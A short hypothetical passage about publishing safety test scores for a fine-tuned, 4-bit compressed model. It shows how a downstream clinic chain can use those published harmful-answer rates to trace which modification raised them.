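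Suppose a software firm fine-tunes Heron-30B on dental appointment notes and then compresses it to 4 bits. The developer's specification lists a worst result of 26% harmful answers for that sequence of changes. The firm runs the same 500 requests on its own file, gets 15%, and publishes the score with the file's identifier. A chain of clinics then adds its system prompt and a document search, repeats the test and gets 22%. Since the firm's file scored 15% without those additions, the clinics have reason to check them first. If the firm had published nothing, the clinics would have had to test its file separately to find out whose change had caused the problem.
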